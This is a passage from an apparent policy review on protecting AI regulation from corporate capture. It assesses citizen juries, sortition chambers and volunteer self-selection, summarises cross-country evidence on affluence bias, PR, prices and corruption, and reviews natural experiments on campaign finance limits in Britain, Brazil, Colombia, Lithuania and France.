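The law would define in advance which public interest the jury had to protect. As in a trial, one side would argue that officials had sacrificed that interest to a private one, and the other would argue that they had not. Jurors would get most of their information from these openly partisan advocates, so no one could gain influence by posing as neutral. In a citizens' assembly, by contrast, members may not know whether an AI company influenced the briefing papers they read.

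The details would vary with the kind of decision. An outside group could request a jury by filing an appeal, or the law could require one for every merger or defence contract above a certain value. Challengers to a defence contract might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company had manipulated officials, while challengers to a merger might only have to show harm to the public. A jury that found capture could overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review. Service would be compulsory, and the courts' usual protections for jurors, such as anonymity, could help prevent bribes and threats.

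Suppose an agency must confirm that a new AI model meets a legal safety standard, and it approves the model after looking only at the developer's own tests. A research group appeals, and a jury must decide whether the agency ignored a check the law required. Jurors could probably do this without learning how the model works. But Bagg would also let some laws define public harm to include dangerous concentrations of power. Jurors would again depend on experts to judge whether a merger of two AI companies creates such a concentration, because that question is much broader. The protection against manipulation therefore depends on how the legislature defines the question, and AI companies would lobby over that definition.

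These juries also need a decision to review. If a legislature never passes an AI liability law, or an agency never opens an investigation, there may be nothing to appeal, and companies often want inaction. Bagg suggests that councils chosen by lot might also evaluate proposals that outside groups want on the political agenda, which would partly fill this gap. His most serious worry about the model is that juries would give opponents of reform another chance to block it. A research group could challenge a lax safety rule before a jury, but a company could also challenge a strict one, and it could usually afford better advocates.

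### Juries for individual legislators

*Constituency Juries* proposes that each member of parliament answer to a jury of about 50 randomly chosen residents of their district. Jurors would serve for three months, with a third of them replaced after each monthly session. Before each session, they would spend about a week learning what the legislator had done and preparing questions. The legislator would then explain those actions in public, and the jury could issue a formal censure or trigger a recall election, in which the district's voters decide whether to keep the legislator.

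Voters normally judge several years of decisions at once, but a jury could respond to a single legislative vote while it still mattered. In one of the article's British examples, Liberal Democrat legislators voted in 2010 to raise the limit on university fees from £3,225 to £9,000 a year, six months after promising to oppose any increase. Voters punished the party at the next election, but the higher fees remained. Under constituency juries, these legislators would have had to defend the change within weeks, and the threat of recall might have stopped some from voting for it. A jury might equally have accepted their explanation that they had to compromise with their coalition partner.

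Such a system would be hard to corrupt because a parliament of 500 would have 25,000 jurors at any time and about 100,000 over a year. Jurors would serve short terms and work about three weeks in total, which would make compulsory service realistic. They would judge laws without writing them, so they would need less training than citizen legislators, and parties would continue to organise parliament.

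A recall still requires an election, and elections cost money. If legislators support the AI liability bill, a super PAC could advertise against it nationwide, hope that some juries trigger recalls, and then fund the campaigns that follow. *Constituency Juries* acknowledges that business will sometimes succeed at this and would require a majority of jurors, or perhaps a larger share, to vote for recall at two sessions in a row. Replacing a third of the jurors between sessions makes it less likely that one unusual draw removes a legislator. Strict limits on contact with jurors would also help, but they would not stop a national advertising campaign.

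The design works best with one legislator per district, so a country that adopted proportional representation would have to rethink it. Juries might also push legislators towards local interests. A jury near a planned data centre might care much more about jobs and electricity prices than about AI safety. Jurors with no firm opinion on a technical question would probably accept whatever explanation the legislator gave.

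### Second chambers

Gastil and Wright, in *Legislature by Lot*, propose a chamber of randomly selected citizens alongside an elected one. Parties and elections would remain, and wealthy interests would have to win over two bodies with different weaknesses. This would help only if the new chamber were hard to capture, and Landa and Pevnick doubt it would be. If it had as much power as the elected chamber, companies would have almost as much reason to court its members as they would if the whole legislature were chosen by lot.

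Some designs limit the power of a chamber chosen by lot so that it is a less attractive target. The political theorist Alex Zakaras would let it accept or reject bills but not amend them. John McCormick would let such a body veto one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision a year, and call one referendum. Landa and Pevnick answer that elected politicians could exploit these limits. They could avoid McCormick's veto by splitting a large law into many small ones. Under Zakaras's rule, they would only need to offer a bill slightly better than the existing law.

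In the liability bill example, suppose existing law makes AI developers pay for 10% of the harm their models cause, most citizens want 90%, and a captured elected chamber passes a bill that sets the share at 15%. A chamber chosen by lot that can only accept or reject the bill should accept it, because rejecting it would leave the share at 10%. A veto is more useful for stopping a favour to industry, such as a cut from 10% to zero. Letting the chamber propose its own bills would strengthen it, but its members would then need more training and time, and industry would have more reason to court them.

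Bagg prefers a second chamber to a pure lottery because the parties would at least argue openly about the agenda. He still expects the chamber's members to follow those parties, because they would want guidance when judging laws across every area of policy. Landa and Pevnick favour purely advisory bodies. If a randomly chosen group studied AI liability and disagreed with current law, voters would have a reason to suspect capture and question their representatives. Landa and Pevnick would even prefer that the public not trust such groups completely, because a company would gain as much from capturing a body whose advice everyone followed as from capturing one with legal power.

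### Who accepts the invitation

All these designs assume that a lottery produces a fair sample, but if service is voluntary, the organisers can draw only from people who accept. Suppose 1% of the population belongs to an organised group, such as people with a large financial stake in AI, and all of them accept. If 3% of everyone else accepts, every 10,000 invitations will produce 100 volunteers from the group and 297 others, so the group will make up about 25% of the volunteers.

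The table gives the results for a 50-person jury drawn at random from the volunteers, for different rates of acceptance among everyone else.

| Others who accept | Group's share of volunteers | Average seats out of 50 | Chance of a majority (26 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.5 | Effectively zero |
| 3% | 25% | 12.6 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 2% | 34% | 16.8 | About 1 in 180 |
| 1% | 50% | 25.1 | 46% |

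At a 3% acceptance rate, the group will almost never have a majority on any given jury. But with 500 juries replaced four times a year, there would be about an 8% chance each year that it had a majority on at least one.

A group can also win without holding a majority of the seats. If 13 of 50 jurors always vote together, they need only 13 of the other 37 to join them. If those 37 were evenly divided and voted independently, the group would win about 98% of the time. Requiring a two-thirds majority would cut this to about 26%, but it would also make it easier for the group to block a decision, since any 17 jurors could then do so.

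Organisers usually respond with quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. Quotas reduce a group's share only if they include a trait that sets its members apart. Suppose everyone in the group has a degree, as do 40% of the population. A quota would limit graduates to 20 of the 50 seats, and the group would hold about 9 seats on average instead of 12.6. If its members matched the population on every quota trait, the quotas would not reduce its share. Landa and Pevnick make the same criticism of replacing people who decline to serve with others of the same age or sex, who may still differ in their opinions or appetite for risk.

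Compulsory service deals with the problem directly. If everyone selected had to serve, the group would have half a seat on average, and about 60% of juries would include none of its members. Bagg and *Constituency Juries* choose this option, which is easiest to defend when service is short. Guerrero rejects it for his three-year legislatures because the state can hardly make people try, even if it forces them to attend. Landa and Pevnick think compulsory terms in high office would restrict personal freedom too much. Higher pay is a weaker remedy, since it may not persuade someone who cares for a parent or runs a small business to move to the capital for three years.

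Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. Suppose a panel needs 25 graduates and 25 non-graduates, but its pool contains 900 graduates and 100 non-graduates. An honest graduate has less than a 3% chance of selection, while one who claims not to have a degree has about a 25% chance. With several quotas at once, claiming a rare combination of traits can raise the chance even further, because the organisers may need someone with that combination to complete the panel. An organised group could work out which combination was scarce and tell its members to claim it.

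Panels often use algorithms to meet the quotas while keeping the draw as fair as possible. The computer scientist Bailey Flanigan and colleagues showed that volunteers could easily manipulate one widely used algorithm by giving false answers. They designed alternatives that avoid giving any volunteer an unusually high chance of selection, so the benefit of lying shrinks as the pool grows. Checking documents would also catch some false claims about age or address. Neither method would guard against people who answer truthfully but have a stake in AI that no one asked about.

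## Comparisons of countries: who gets their way under different electoral systems

Dozens of countries have used proportional representation (PR) or majoritarian rules for generations, so researchers can compare the results, which they can't yet do for government by lottery. Most studies test whether policy follows the wishes of richer citizens more closely than those of poorer ones. "Congruence" is how closely what the government does, or what legislators believe, matches what a group of citizens wants. The "affluence bias" is the gap in congruence between rich and poor. Other researchers look for signs that producers or corrupt officials gain at the public's expense, such as high prices.

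### The American dispute

The current debate began in the United States. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe*, by Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, describes how the political scientist Martin Gilens took about 1,800 survey questions on proposed policies, sorted the answers by income, and checked which proposals the government later adopted. In 2012 he reported that policy followed the preferences of people with high incomes, and that the preferences of poor or even middle-income people made no difference when they clearly disagreed with high-income people. Two years later Gilens and Benjamin Page added interest groups to the analysis. They concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

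Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, summarise the replies. Several critics pointed out that income groups usually want similar things, so middle-income people get most of the policies they favour and the rich have only a small advantage. Gilens called this "democracy by coincidence", since the middle class is protected only while the rich happen to agree with it. In 2020, Bowman reran the analysis under many definitions of disagreement and policy change. The preferences of the wealthy affected what the government adopted, and those of the middle class and the poor did not have the same effect. But how often each group won its disputes depended so much on the definitions that some results contradicted others.

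Even if Gilens was right, American data alone can't show why the rich have an advantage. The United States has majoritarian elections, expensive campaigns, weak unions and high inequality all at once, and any of these might be the cause.

### Thirty European countries

Persson and Sundell collected the largest set of comparable cases. They searched international surveys for questions about specific policies, such as closing nuclear power plants, allowing same-sex marriage or cutting taxes. This gave them about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017, with answers from about two million people. Research assistants then checked parliamentary minutes, budgets and other records to see whether each proposal had become policy within five years.

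A group's congruence is the share of its members who got the outcome they wanted, either because they supported a proposal the government adopted or because they opposed one it didn't adopt. Suppose 60% of the rich and 50% of the poor want a tax cut. If the government adopts it, congruence is 60% for the rich and 50% for the poor. If it doesn't, congruence is 40% for the rich and still 50% for the poor. The table gives average congruence for the poorest fifth, the middle three-fifths and the richest fifth, and a cruder measure, how often the majority of each group got its way.

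| Measure | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average congruence | 53.7% | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Majority got its way | 40% | 51% | 48% |

The rich do better than the poor on both measures, but on the second the middle class does best. Persson and Sundell trust the second measure less, because a small change in the wording of a question can turn a majority into a minority. On their main measure, the gap between rich and poor is small (2 to 5 percentage points in most countries) but very consistent. Policy was closer to the views of the rich on 64% of the proposals and in 92% of the years. Congruence varied more between countries than between rich and poor within a country. For example, it was about 58% for low-income citizens of Denmark and Portugal, slightly above the average for high-income Europeans.

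Part of the gap may come from inertia. On average, 51.3% of the poor supported a proposed change, compared with 48.0% of the rich. If governments ignored everyone's preferences and adopted 20% of proposals at random, the rich would still get their way about 2 percentage points more often, because they more often prefer things as they are and most proposals fail. That would be more than half of the 3.4-point gap. Inertia still benefits an industry that the law hardly regulates, such as AI.

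Persson and Sundell then tested four common explanations for the gap: income inequality, weak campaign finance rules, low union membership and low turnout. None had a statistically significant link to it. For campaign finance, they used experts' ratings, from 0 (no) to 4 (yes), of whether a country required disclosure of donations to national campaigns. These ratings don't cover limits on contributions or spending. An American super PAC, for example, must disclose its donors but can accept donations of any size.

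The result is also too imprecise to show that disclosure makes no difference. Each step up the disclosure scale was associated with a gap 0.27 points wider (standard error 0.51). At the 95% confidence level, moving from no disclosure to full disclosure could have done anything from narrowing the gap by about 3 points, nearly all of it, to widening it by about 5.

Their study provides even less evidence about PR, which they did not test. Nearly all of the 30 countries use some form of it, with Britain and France as the main exceptions. The study does show that the rich can keep an advantage in countries where parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes.

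### Who votes and who governs

PR mainly affects who gets into parliament and government. If the poor lose because their parties are too often out of power, a fairer electoral system should help them. *Poor choices?* (Lindqvist, Persson and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with much of the same policy data, but looked at individuals instead of income groups. It matched nearly 300,000 survey respondents in 32 European countries with the parties that formed governments over 197 election periods.

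Richer people had an electoral advantage. In the top tenth of incomes, 85.3% said they had voted in the last election, against 72.5% in the bottom tenth. Richer voters also had parties closer to their position on the left–right scale, and their preferred party was in government 50.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the poorest. Congruence rose steadily with income, from 52.2% in the bottom tenth to 57.5% in the top.

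But the electoral advantage explained almost none of the gap in congruence. Having a preferred party in government raised a person's congruence by only 0.87 points. Since the richest were only 3.7 percentage points more likely to have that party in government, this accounts for about 0.03 points of a gap of more than 5. Accounting for turnout and closeness to parties did not change this result. If these estimates are right, a reform that gave the parties of the poor as many years in office as those of the rich would barely reduce the affluence bias.

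Lindqvist and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Donors and interest groups may influence governments after elections, whoever wins, or the parties may all favour the rich before the election, so voters have no real alternative. In *Representing the rich*, Schakel (2020) found evidence for the second in many countries. Party programmes were closer to the preferences of richer citizens, and even left-wing parties' programmes were no closer to the preferences of the poor than to those of the rich. PR should make it easier for a new party to offer the missing alternative, as in Myerson's model, but European voters have mostly had PR for decades and the bias is still there.

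### Testing the electoral system itself

Lupu and Warner (2022), in *Why are the affluent better represented around the world?*, compared electoral systems more directly. They used surveys in which legislators and citizens placed themselves on a left–right scale, and kept 285 cases, each covering one country in one year, mostly in Europe and Latin America. For each case they measured how far the distribution of legislators' positions was from that of the poorest fifth of citizens and from that of the richest fifth. Their measure, the earth mover's distance, treats each distribution as a pile of earth and calculates the work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

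Legislators were on average somewhat closer to the rich, although in some countries and years they were closer to the poor. To explain the differences, Lupu and Warner tried 13 machine-learning methods on 18 characteristics of countries. The best was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and they ranked each characteristic by how much it helped the forest predict the affluence bias. Disproportionality, the mismatch between parties' votes and seats, came last, and the forest never used it. Economic development, corruption, inequality, the share of women in the legislature and clientelism (politicians trading personal favours for votes) ranked near the top. The bias was larger where corruption, clientelism and inequality were higher, though no single factor accounted for much of it.

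The result counts against PR, but less than the ranking suggests. Lupu and Warner had no disproportionality score for 37% of their cases, more than for any other characteristic, and filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Disproportionality is also an imperfect guide to a country's electoral rules. In their primer for the Center for Effective Government, Buisseret and Prato (2025) point out that the British Labour Party won 40% of the votes and 40% of the seats in 2017. In 2024, under the same rules, it won 33% of the votes and 63% of the seats, which looks much less like PR.

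In *Mind the gap*, Bernauer, Giger and Rosset (2015) studied the number of seats per district in 24 parliamentary democracies. They found that parties represented the views of poor citizens less well than those of the rich, and that having more seats per district helped to close the gap. Persson and Sundell cite Eric Guntermann (2021), who found that PR did not make ideological representation more equal, and Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov, who found that the electoral system hardly affected how well policy followed public opinion in general.

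These findings may be compatible. Bernauer and colleagues compared citizens with parties, and larger districts let more parties survive, including some that poorer voters like. But those parties may then stay in opposition or give way in coalition talks, in which case PR would widen the choice on the ballot without changing policy much.

Campaign finance ranked below average in Lupu and Warner's worldwide comparison, but became far more important when they looked only at 16 Western European countries. Although they call the variable "political donation restrictions", it too measures disclosure requirements. The ranking shows that disclosure helps to predict the bias within Western Europe, but not whether stricter disclosure goes with more bias or less. Persson and Sundell, who compared each country with itself over time, found no clear link. Lupu and Warner also compared countries with one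 another, so their result may reflect some lasting difference between, say, Nordic and southern European countries that has little to do with disclosure.

### Four countries with PR

Schakel found that policy in the Netherlands responded much more strongly to the rich than to people with low and middle incomes, whose views had little or no independent influence when they disagreed with the rich. He chose the Netherlands because its low income inequality, small role for money in politics and highly proportional electoral system should make it one of the easiest places for ordinary citizens to get their way. Turnout explained only part of the gap. At every income level, policy followed the views of voters more than those of non-voters, but rich non-voters still had far more influence than poor voters.

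Mathisen and colleagues combined the Dutch data with similar studies of Germany, Norway and Sweden, which also use PR, covering nearly 2,000 proposals. When support among rich and poor differed by at least 10 points, an extra 10 points of support among the rich raised a proposal's chance of adoption within two years by about 5.6 points, while extra support among the poor made no detectable difference. The middle class did no better than the poor when it disagreed with the rich by at least that much.

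Mathisen and colleagues also identified 426 proposals on which the poor and the middle class largely agreed with each other but not with the rich. Iversen and Soskice's model predicts that these two classes will form a coalition under PR and get their way, but their shared preferences had no apparent effect on policy. If this result holds, it is a serious problem for the model, but Mathisen and colleagues warn that it depends on where they drew the line between agreement and disagreement.

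Measured by the same method, the bias was larger in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden than in the United States, and about the same in Norway. This is hard to reconcile with how much these countries redistribute. Iversen and Soskice report that taxes and benefits cut the poverty rate by 13% in the United States in 1994 and by 82% in Sweden.

Mathisen and colleagues think this is because left-wing parties and unions built generous welfare states after the Second World War, and more recent governments have argued over changes to them. The American proposals in Gilens's data included tax cuts of more than a trillion dollars and the privatisation of Social Security, the public pension system. Proposals to cut redistribution were rarer and milder in the European data. A Swedish government might side with the rich as often as an American one but do much less damage to everyone else. The measure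 records who won each dispute but not how much was at stake, so it cannot rank countries by how badly the rich have captured them.

The surveys also differ in who wrote the questions, which affects the comparison. The German questions came from commercial pollsters, who tend to ask about proposals already under discussion, and the German government adopted 57% of those proposals within two years. Academics wrote the Swedish questions, and the Swedish government adopted only 13% of the proposals in them.

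### Why PR has not removed the bias

Donations are unlikely to be the main reason the rich have influence in these four countries, because campaigns there are far cheaper than in the United States and public subsidies pay for most of them. Lobbying by business is also a weaker explanation than in the United States, because unions have a formal place beside employers in policymaking, particularly in Norway and Sweden.

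Mathisen and colleagues think the argument about politicians' backgrounds fits best. Legislators in all four countries are mostly university-educated professionals from the top 20% or 30% of incomes, and politicians judge the opinions of richer citizens more accurately than those of poorer ones. A lottery would address this influence through a shared outlook more directly than PR does. Schakel's statistical test found no effect of politicians' backgrounds, but his case study of a Dutch pension reform gave the idea some support. There, the main left-wing parties themselves favoured raising the retirement age rapidly, against the wishes of poorer citizens, and the unions were too weak to stop them.

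In Norway, Mathisen and colleagues found that the bias on economic and welfare issues was too small to distinguish from zero. If the state's dependence on investment also helped explain the bias, it should be largest on economic questions, where investors have most at stake.

Some of the apparent influence of affluent people on politicians may be politicians' influence on them. People with more money and education pay more attention to politics, so they may learn from politicians which proposals are realistic and adopt their views. Mathisen and colleagues doubt that this explains everything. Before 1998, left-wing governments in these countries responded to the poor and the middle class as much as to the rich on economic and welfare issues, while right-wing governments mostly followed the rich. It is hard to see why affluent people would have adopted the views of politicians on only one side,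 or only on some subjects.

### Affluent households and billionaires

All these studies compare broad income groups. Persson and Sundell's "rich" are the top fifth, and Mathisen and colleagues look at people around the 90th percentile, such as doctors, senior civil servants and software engineers. Surveys provide little information about much richer people because they include so few of them. A random sample of two million people would contain, on average, fewer than one billionaire.

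Schakel acknowledges that he measured income, not wealth, that real power may belong to the top 1% or 0.1%, and that surveys miss any influence the rich have over what everyone else believes. He concludes that he has probably underestimated political inequality. That is plausible for taxes, on which a surgeon and a billionaire may broadly agree.

The affluent and the very rich may have opposite interests on AI. A software engineer in the top tenth of earners may want strict rules because AI threatens her job, while the owner of an AI company wants none. If a government then blocked the rules, the result would count as a defeat for the affluent under the standard method, even though a much richer person had won. A small affluence bias therefore doesn't prove that a country is safe from a few very rich donors, and they may not be the cause of a large one.

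### Governments of the left and right

PR could still help indirectly if it brought different parties to power. Iversen and Soskice counted the years of left-wing and right-wing government in 17 rich democracies between 1945 and 1998, leaving out centrist governments.

| Electoral system | Years of left government | Years of right government | Share of years on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 342 | 120 | 26% |
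| Majoritarian | 86 | 256 | 75% |

The left governed for most of these years in eight of the nine countries with PR, and the right did in all eight majoritarian countries. The sample is only 17 countries, but a split this clear is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The electoral system may not be the cause, however. Several European countries adopted proportional representation in the early twentieth century, when workers' parties were growing fast and established parties feared losing most of their seats. A strong labour movement could have produced both the new electoral system and the left-wing governments that followed.

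A left-wing government also protects poorer citizens only if it behaves differently from a right-wing one. Mathisen and colleagues found that it often did. Over the whole period, the bias towards the rich was smaller under left-wing governments in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. In Sweden, a cabinet made up entirely of left-wing parties responded about equally to the rich and the middle class. In Norway, the bias was larger under the left, but this difference disappeared when they looked only at economic and welfare issues.

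The difference between left and right on those issues vanished after 1998, by which time many social democratic parties had moved towards the centre and become more market-friendly. PR may therefore have protected poorer citizens well in the 1960s and 1970s, when it helped to bring parties with close ties to unions to power. It would protect them less today if it brings in parties that govern much like their opponents. Neither left nor right has a traditional position on AI that donors would have to overcome, so it is hard to predict whether more left-wing governments would mean stricter rules.

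### Prices

Rogowski and Kayser, by contrast, expected majoritarian rules to protect the public better, by favouring consumers over producers. In *Electoral Systems and Real Prices* (2008), they compared price levels in the rich countries of the OECD in 1990. Other things being equal, prices were on average about 10% lower in countries with single-member districts than in those with PR. The result did not depend on any one country, including the United States.

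A comparison at a single date can't rule out some other difference between the two groups of countries as the cause. *Electoral Systems and Real Prices* (Rogowski, Chang and Kayser) therefore covers 23 OECD countries from 1970 to 2000, a period when France, Italy, Japan and New Zealand all changed their electoral systems. Comparing each country with itself over time removes the effect of permanent national differences, such as Switzerland's high wages. The link between electoral rules and prices remained, and was clearest when gaps in the data were filled with statistical estimates. *Electoral Systems and the Balance of Consumer-Producer Power* (Chang, Kayser and colleagues, 2011) later found a similar difference of about 10% in a large sample that included developing countries.

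The panel is stronger evidence than the first comparison, but it relies heavily on four countries that were changing in other ways. New Zealand opened its markets to foreign competition in the decade before it adopted PR. Japan moved to mostly single-member districts in the 1990s, while its economy was stagnating after a property and stock market crash, so its prices might have fallen relative to those of other countries under any electoral system.

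High prices are also only an indirect sign of capture. "Producers" include farmers, shopkeepers and unionised workers as well as corporations, and a rule that keeps food expensive may support thousands of small farms. Rogowski and colleagues recognise that their result appears to conflict with other research, which links PR to lower income inequality and higher public spending. Both could be true, for example if a country protects its producers at consumers' expense and then compensates the poorest through benefits.

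Consumer prices would reflect some favours to AI companies but not others. If a regulator let data centres pass the cost of new power lines on to households, electricity bills would rise. Exempting the companies from liability might leave the price of AI subscriptions unchanged, or even lower it, while other people bore the risk of an accident.

### Corruption

Research on corruption deals with misuse of office more directly, and it examines the separate rules that make up PR. *Electoral Rules and Corruption* (Persson, Tabellini and Trebbi, 2003) compared about 80 democracies in the 1990s. Countries with more seats per district had less corruption, which supports Myerson's argument that corrupt parties do worse when voters can easily switch to new ones. Countries where more legislators won their seats through party lists had more corruption. A legislator who owes the seat to party leaders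 has less to fear from voters than one who runs under their own name and can be voted out individually.

PR usually combines large districts with party lists, which have opposite effects on corruption. In a 2001 version of their study, Persson and colleagues judged that the lists mattered more and that PR went with more corruption overall. By 2003 they had concluded that the effects roughly cancelled out, and that a complete switch from PR to majoritarian rules would reduce corruption only slightly. The balance between the two effects evidently depends on how one analyses the data, which is a reason for caution about both versions.

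In 2005 Jana Kunicová and Susan Rose-Ackerman found more corruption under PR than under plurality voting. Corruption was highest under closed lists, where the party fixes the order of its candidates, especially in countries with a president. In 2007 Eric Chang and Miriam Golden found that corruption rose with the number of seats per district under open lists but fell under closed lists. In districts of more than about 15 seats, open lists were associated with more corruption than closed ones.

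Chang and Golden attribute the pattern to competition within parties. In a district with 20 seats, a candidate on an open list may have a dozen or more rivals from their own party, and needs money to stand out. An AI company could pay for the advertising of whichever candidate is friendliest to it. On this evidence, Myerson's districts of about 20 seats would be safer with closed lists, despite the power these give party leaders, or with strict limits on what individual candidates may raise and spend.

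These comparisons rely largely on ratings of how corrupt a country seems to businesspeople and experts. Such ratings probably measure bribery better than lawful influence. A country could get an excellent score even if its officials sincerely accepted everything the AI industry told them.

Reformers who want PR in the United States face a further difficulty because most research on switching to PR, as Buisseret and Prato note, comes from parliamentary systems, in which the government needs majority support in the legislature. An American president would stay in office without a majority in Congress and might have to assemble a different coalition for each bill. Voters would then find it harder to tell which party had blocked an AI liability law, and donors could look for the cheapest set of votes on each bill.

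## Studies of what happened when money rules changed

Countries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of one rule. Researchers can learn more from a change in the law, especially one that affects only some places or candidates. In these natural experiments, they compare affected and unaffected groups before and after the change, or places just above and just below an arbitrary line in the law. The politicians studied include Colombian mayors, French parliamentary candidates and American state legislators, but none of the studies concerns AI companies.

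### Limits on campaign spending

Studies of both British and Brazilian elections suggest that spending limits help challengers on balance. Incumbents raise money more easily, so without a limit they may outspend the challenger. Critics argue that limits protect incumbents, because voters already know the sitting member and a challenger may have to spend heavily to catch up.

Britain has limited candidates' spending since 1883, when Parliament acted after a notoriously corrupt and expensive general election. For *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, Fouirnaies (2016) collected the accounts of more than 58,000 candidates for the House of Commons between 1885 and 2010. A formula set each constituency's limit, with extra allowances for rural "county" seats. Reforms in 1917, 1929 and 1948 cut limits more in county seats than in urban "borough" seats. If limits affect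 elections, county elections should therefore have changed more than borough elections.

Fouirnaies estimates that raising the spending limit by £100,000, in 2018 prices, increased average campaign spending by £43,000, reduced the number of candidates per constituency by 0.3 to 0.4, and raised the incumbent's vote share by about 15 percentage points. The average limit was only £38,000, however, and a £10,000 rise would add about 1.5 points to the incumbent's share.

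Incumbents might do well under loose limits because they are good politicians and can spend more on telling voters so. To allow for this, Fouirnaies also compared the same candidates before and after they won their seats. Holding the seat added about 2.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share, and a limit £100,000 higher added another 2 points, which works out at 0.2 points per £10,000. This estimate and the earlier one both imply that limits hurt incumbents, but this one is only about a seventh as large.

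Rural roads and communications were improving when Parliament cut the county limits, which could have changed rural elections regardless of the limits, but the results held when Fouirnaies allowed for separate trends in counties and boroughs. A different party introduced each of the three reforms, which makes a partisan motive less likely. The study also suggests that looser limits brought in more upper-class candidates, identified by their titles and honours, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

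Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (*Money and Politics*, 2022) studied a Brazilian reform that limited spending in mayoral elections. A break in the rule gave otherwise similar municipalities different limits. Stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and relied less on their own money, and fewer incumbents won re-election. But Avis and colleagues found no significant short-run gains in education or health. Making incumbents easier to replace helps prevent capture only if their replacements govern differently, which the Brazilian evidence does not show.

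A spending limit could still weaken donors by making their money less useful. In Grossman and Helpman's model, parties grant favours to donors because donations win votes. A candidate who has already spent the legal maximum cannot use another donation, so the donor has nothing to offer, at least through the candidate's own campaign.

British limits now rarely have this effect. Candidates spent 75% of the legal maximum on average between 1885 and 1911, but only about a third in recent years, according to the research network CEPR.

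### Limits and bans on contributions

A contribution limit is meant to stop any one donor from becoming important enough to demand something in return. The clearest evidence that it can work comes from Colombia, where mayors award many small contracts and every donor and contractor has an identity number. Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz (2021) used these numbers in *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?* to match donations with contracts after the 2011 mayoral elections.

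Donors to candidates who narrowly won received about three more contracts each than donors to candidates who narrowly lost. In the municipality of Amalfi, one donor gave the future mayor $3,000, or 22% of the campaign's contributions, and later signed 86 contracts worth more than half a million dollars. Only five went through competitive tender.

Colombia's limit on a campaign's total contributions jumps from about $17,000 to about $32,000 when a municipality reaches 25,000 registered voters. No single donor may give more than 10% of that limit, so the largest legal donation rises from about $1,700 to about $3,200. A town with 24,900 voters should otherwise be much like one with 25,100.

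Under the looser limit, the top donor's share of campaign revenue was 9.1 percentage points higher than under the tighter one, each donor to the winner received three more contracts, and cost overruns on donors' contracts were 214% larger. The 2020 draft by Gulzar and colleagues found no sign that the limits changed how competitive elections were or what kind of mayor won. The tighter limit therefore seems to have worked mainly by making the largest donors less important to the mayor.

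Colombian law sets the same limit for total contributions and spending, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two limits. The setting is also unusual, since only a quarter of Colombians identified with a party in 2011 and most donors appear to have been local business owners who wanted contracts. An AI company that wants to change a national law has a harder task than a builder who wants a contract to repair a town's roads.

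Colombian campaigns also had to report their donors, and the authorities published the reports online. In 2011, 89% of mayoral candidates complied. Researchers used the reports to trace the favours, but disclosure evidently did not prevent them. To spot a favour, voters would have had to compare thousands of donations with a separate database of contracts, and mayors could not run for immediate re-election.

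*Pay-to-Play* (Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño, 2025) followed Colombian donors and contracts from 2011 to 2025. Donors kept receiving contracts even after they lost their political connections in later elections, which suggests that a donation buys a lasting place in the contracting system. If so, a new limit on donations would take years to remove the influence that earlier donations bought. Colombia already bars donors who give more than 2% of a candidate's maximum budget from the municipality's contracts, but officials commonly award them contracts anyway.

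Lithuania went further and banned corporate donations from January 2012. Baltrunaite (2017), in *Political Contributions and Public Procurement*, examined 250,000 government contracts awarded between 2008 and 2013. Before the ban, companies that donated won more often than other bidders. Afterwards, their chance of winning fell by five percentage points relative to companies that had not donated, which closed the gap.

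Lithuania awarded most contracts by sealed bids under close supervision, so officials could not simply choose a favourite. Baltrunaite thinks they leaked information about rival bids. Donors had an advantage only in tenders with several bidders, where such information would help. Before the ban, donors also more often won by a narrow margin. After it, former donors cut their prices by an estimated 24%.

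Public procurement makes up about 14% of Lithuania's GDP, and former donors won 29% of the contracts. The extra cost was therefore roughly 0.14 × 0.29 × 0.24, or almost 1% of GDP. Some of the cheaper goods may have been of lower quality, but this rough estimate still implies that corporate donations cost the public far more than the parties received from them.

The law also halved the maximum individual donation and introduced state funding, which supplied 66% of the six largest parties' income in 2012. The ban may have worked only because parties no longer needed the companies' money. Baltrunaite found no evidence that individual donations replaced corporate ones in the first two years.

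But company owners can still donate as individuals. According to LRT's *Lithuanian defence minister received campaign funds from arms firms* (2025), a shareholder in one defence company gave €5,000 to the minister's 2024 campaign, and the head of another gave €4,000. Their companies later competed for public contracts. The donations alone do not show that anyone received a favour, but they came from people whose companies the law was meant to keep out of campaign funding.

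France banned corporate donations in 1995. *How Bans on Corporate Political Donations Influence Campaign Platforms* (Cagé, Le Pennec and Mougin, 2026) compares the leaflets that parliamentary candidates sent to voters in 1993 and 1997. About a third of candidates had received corporate money before the ban. Those who lost more corporate money wrote less about local places and local economic issues, such as construction and shops, and more about national politics. Losing one standard deviation of corporate donations reduced the local emphasis by 13% of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

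Candidates from outside the mainstream parties also adopted more extreme language. Many French donors were small local firms, so the ban may have removed a moderating influence as well as a corrupting one. In the working paper *Corporate Donations and Political Rhetoric* (2021), Cagé and colleagues looked for signs that elected members had been repaying donors, and found no significant change in members' parliamentary questions or speeches after the ban. Parties replaced some of the lost money with their own contributions. The study covers one election on either side of the ban, so it is also hard to know whether the two groups of candidates were already changing differently.

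### After Citizens United

In January 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that the law could not restrict independent political spending by corporations and unions, meaning spending that is not coordinated with a candidate. Two months later, a lower court removed the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible.

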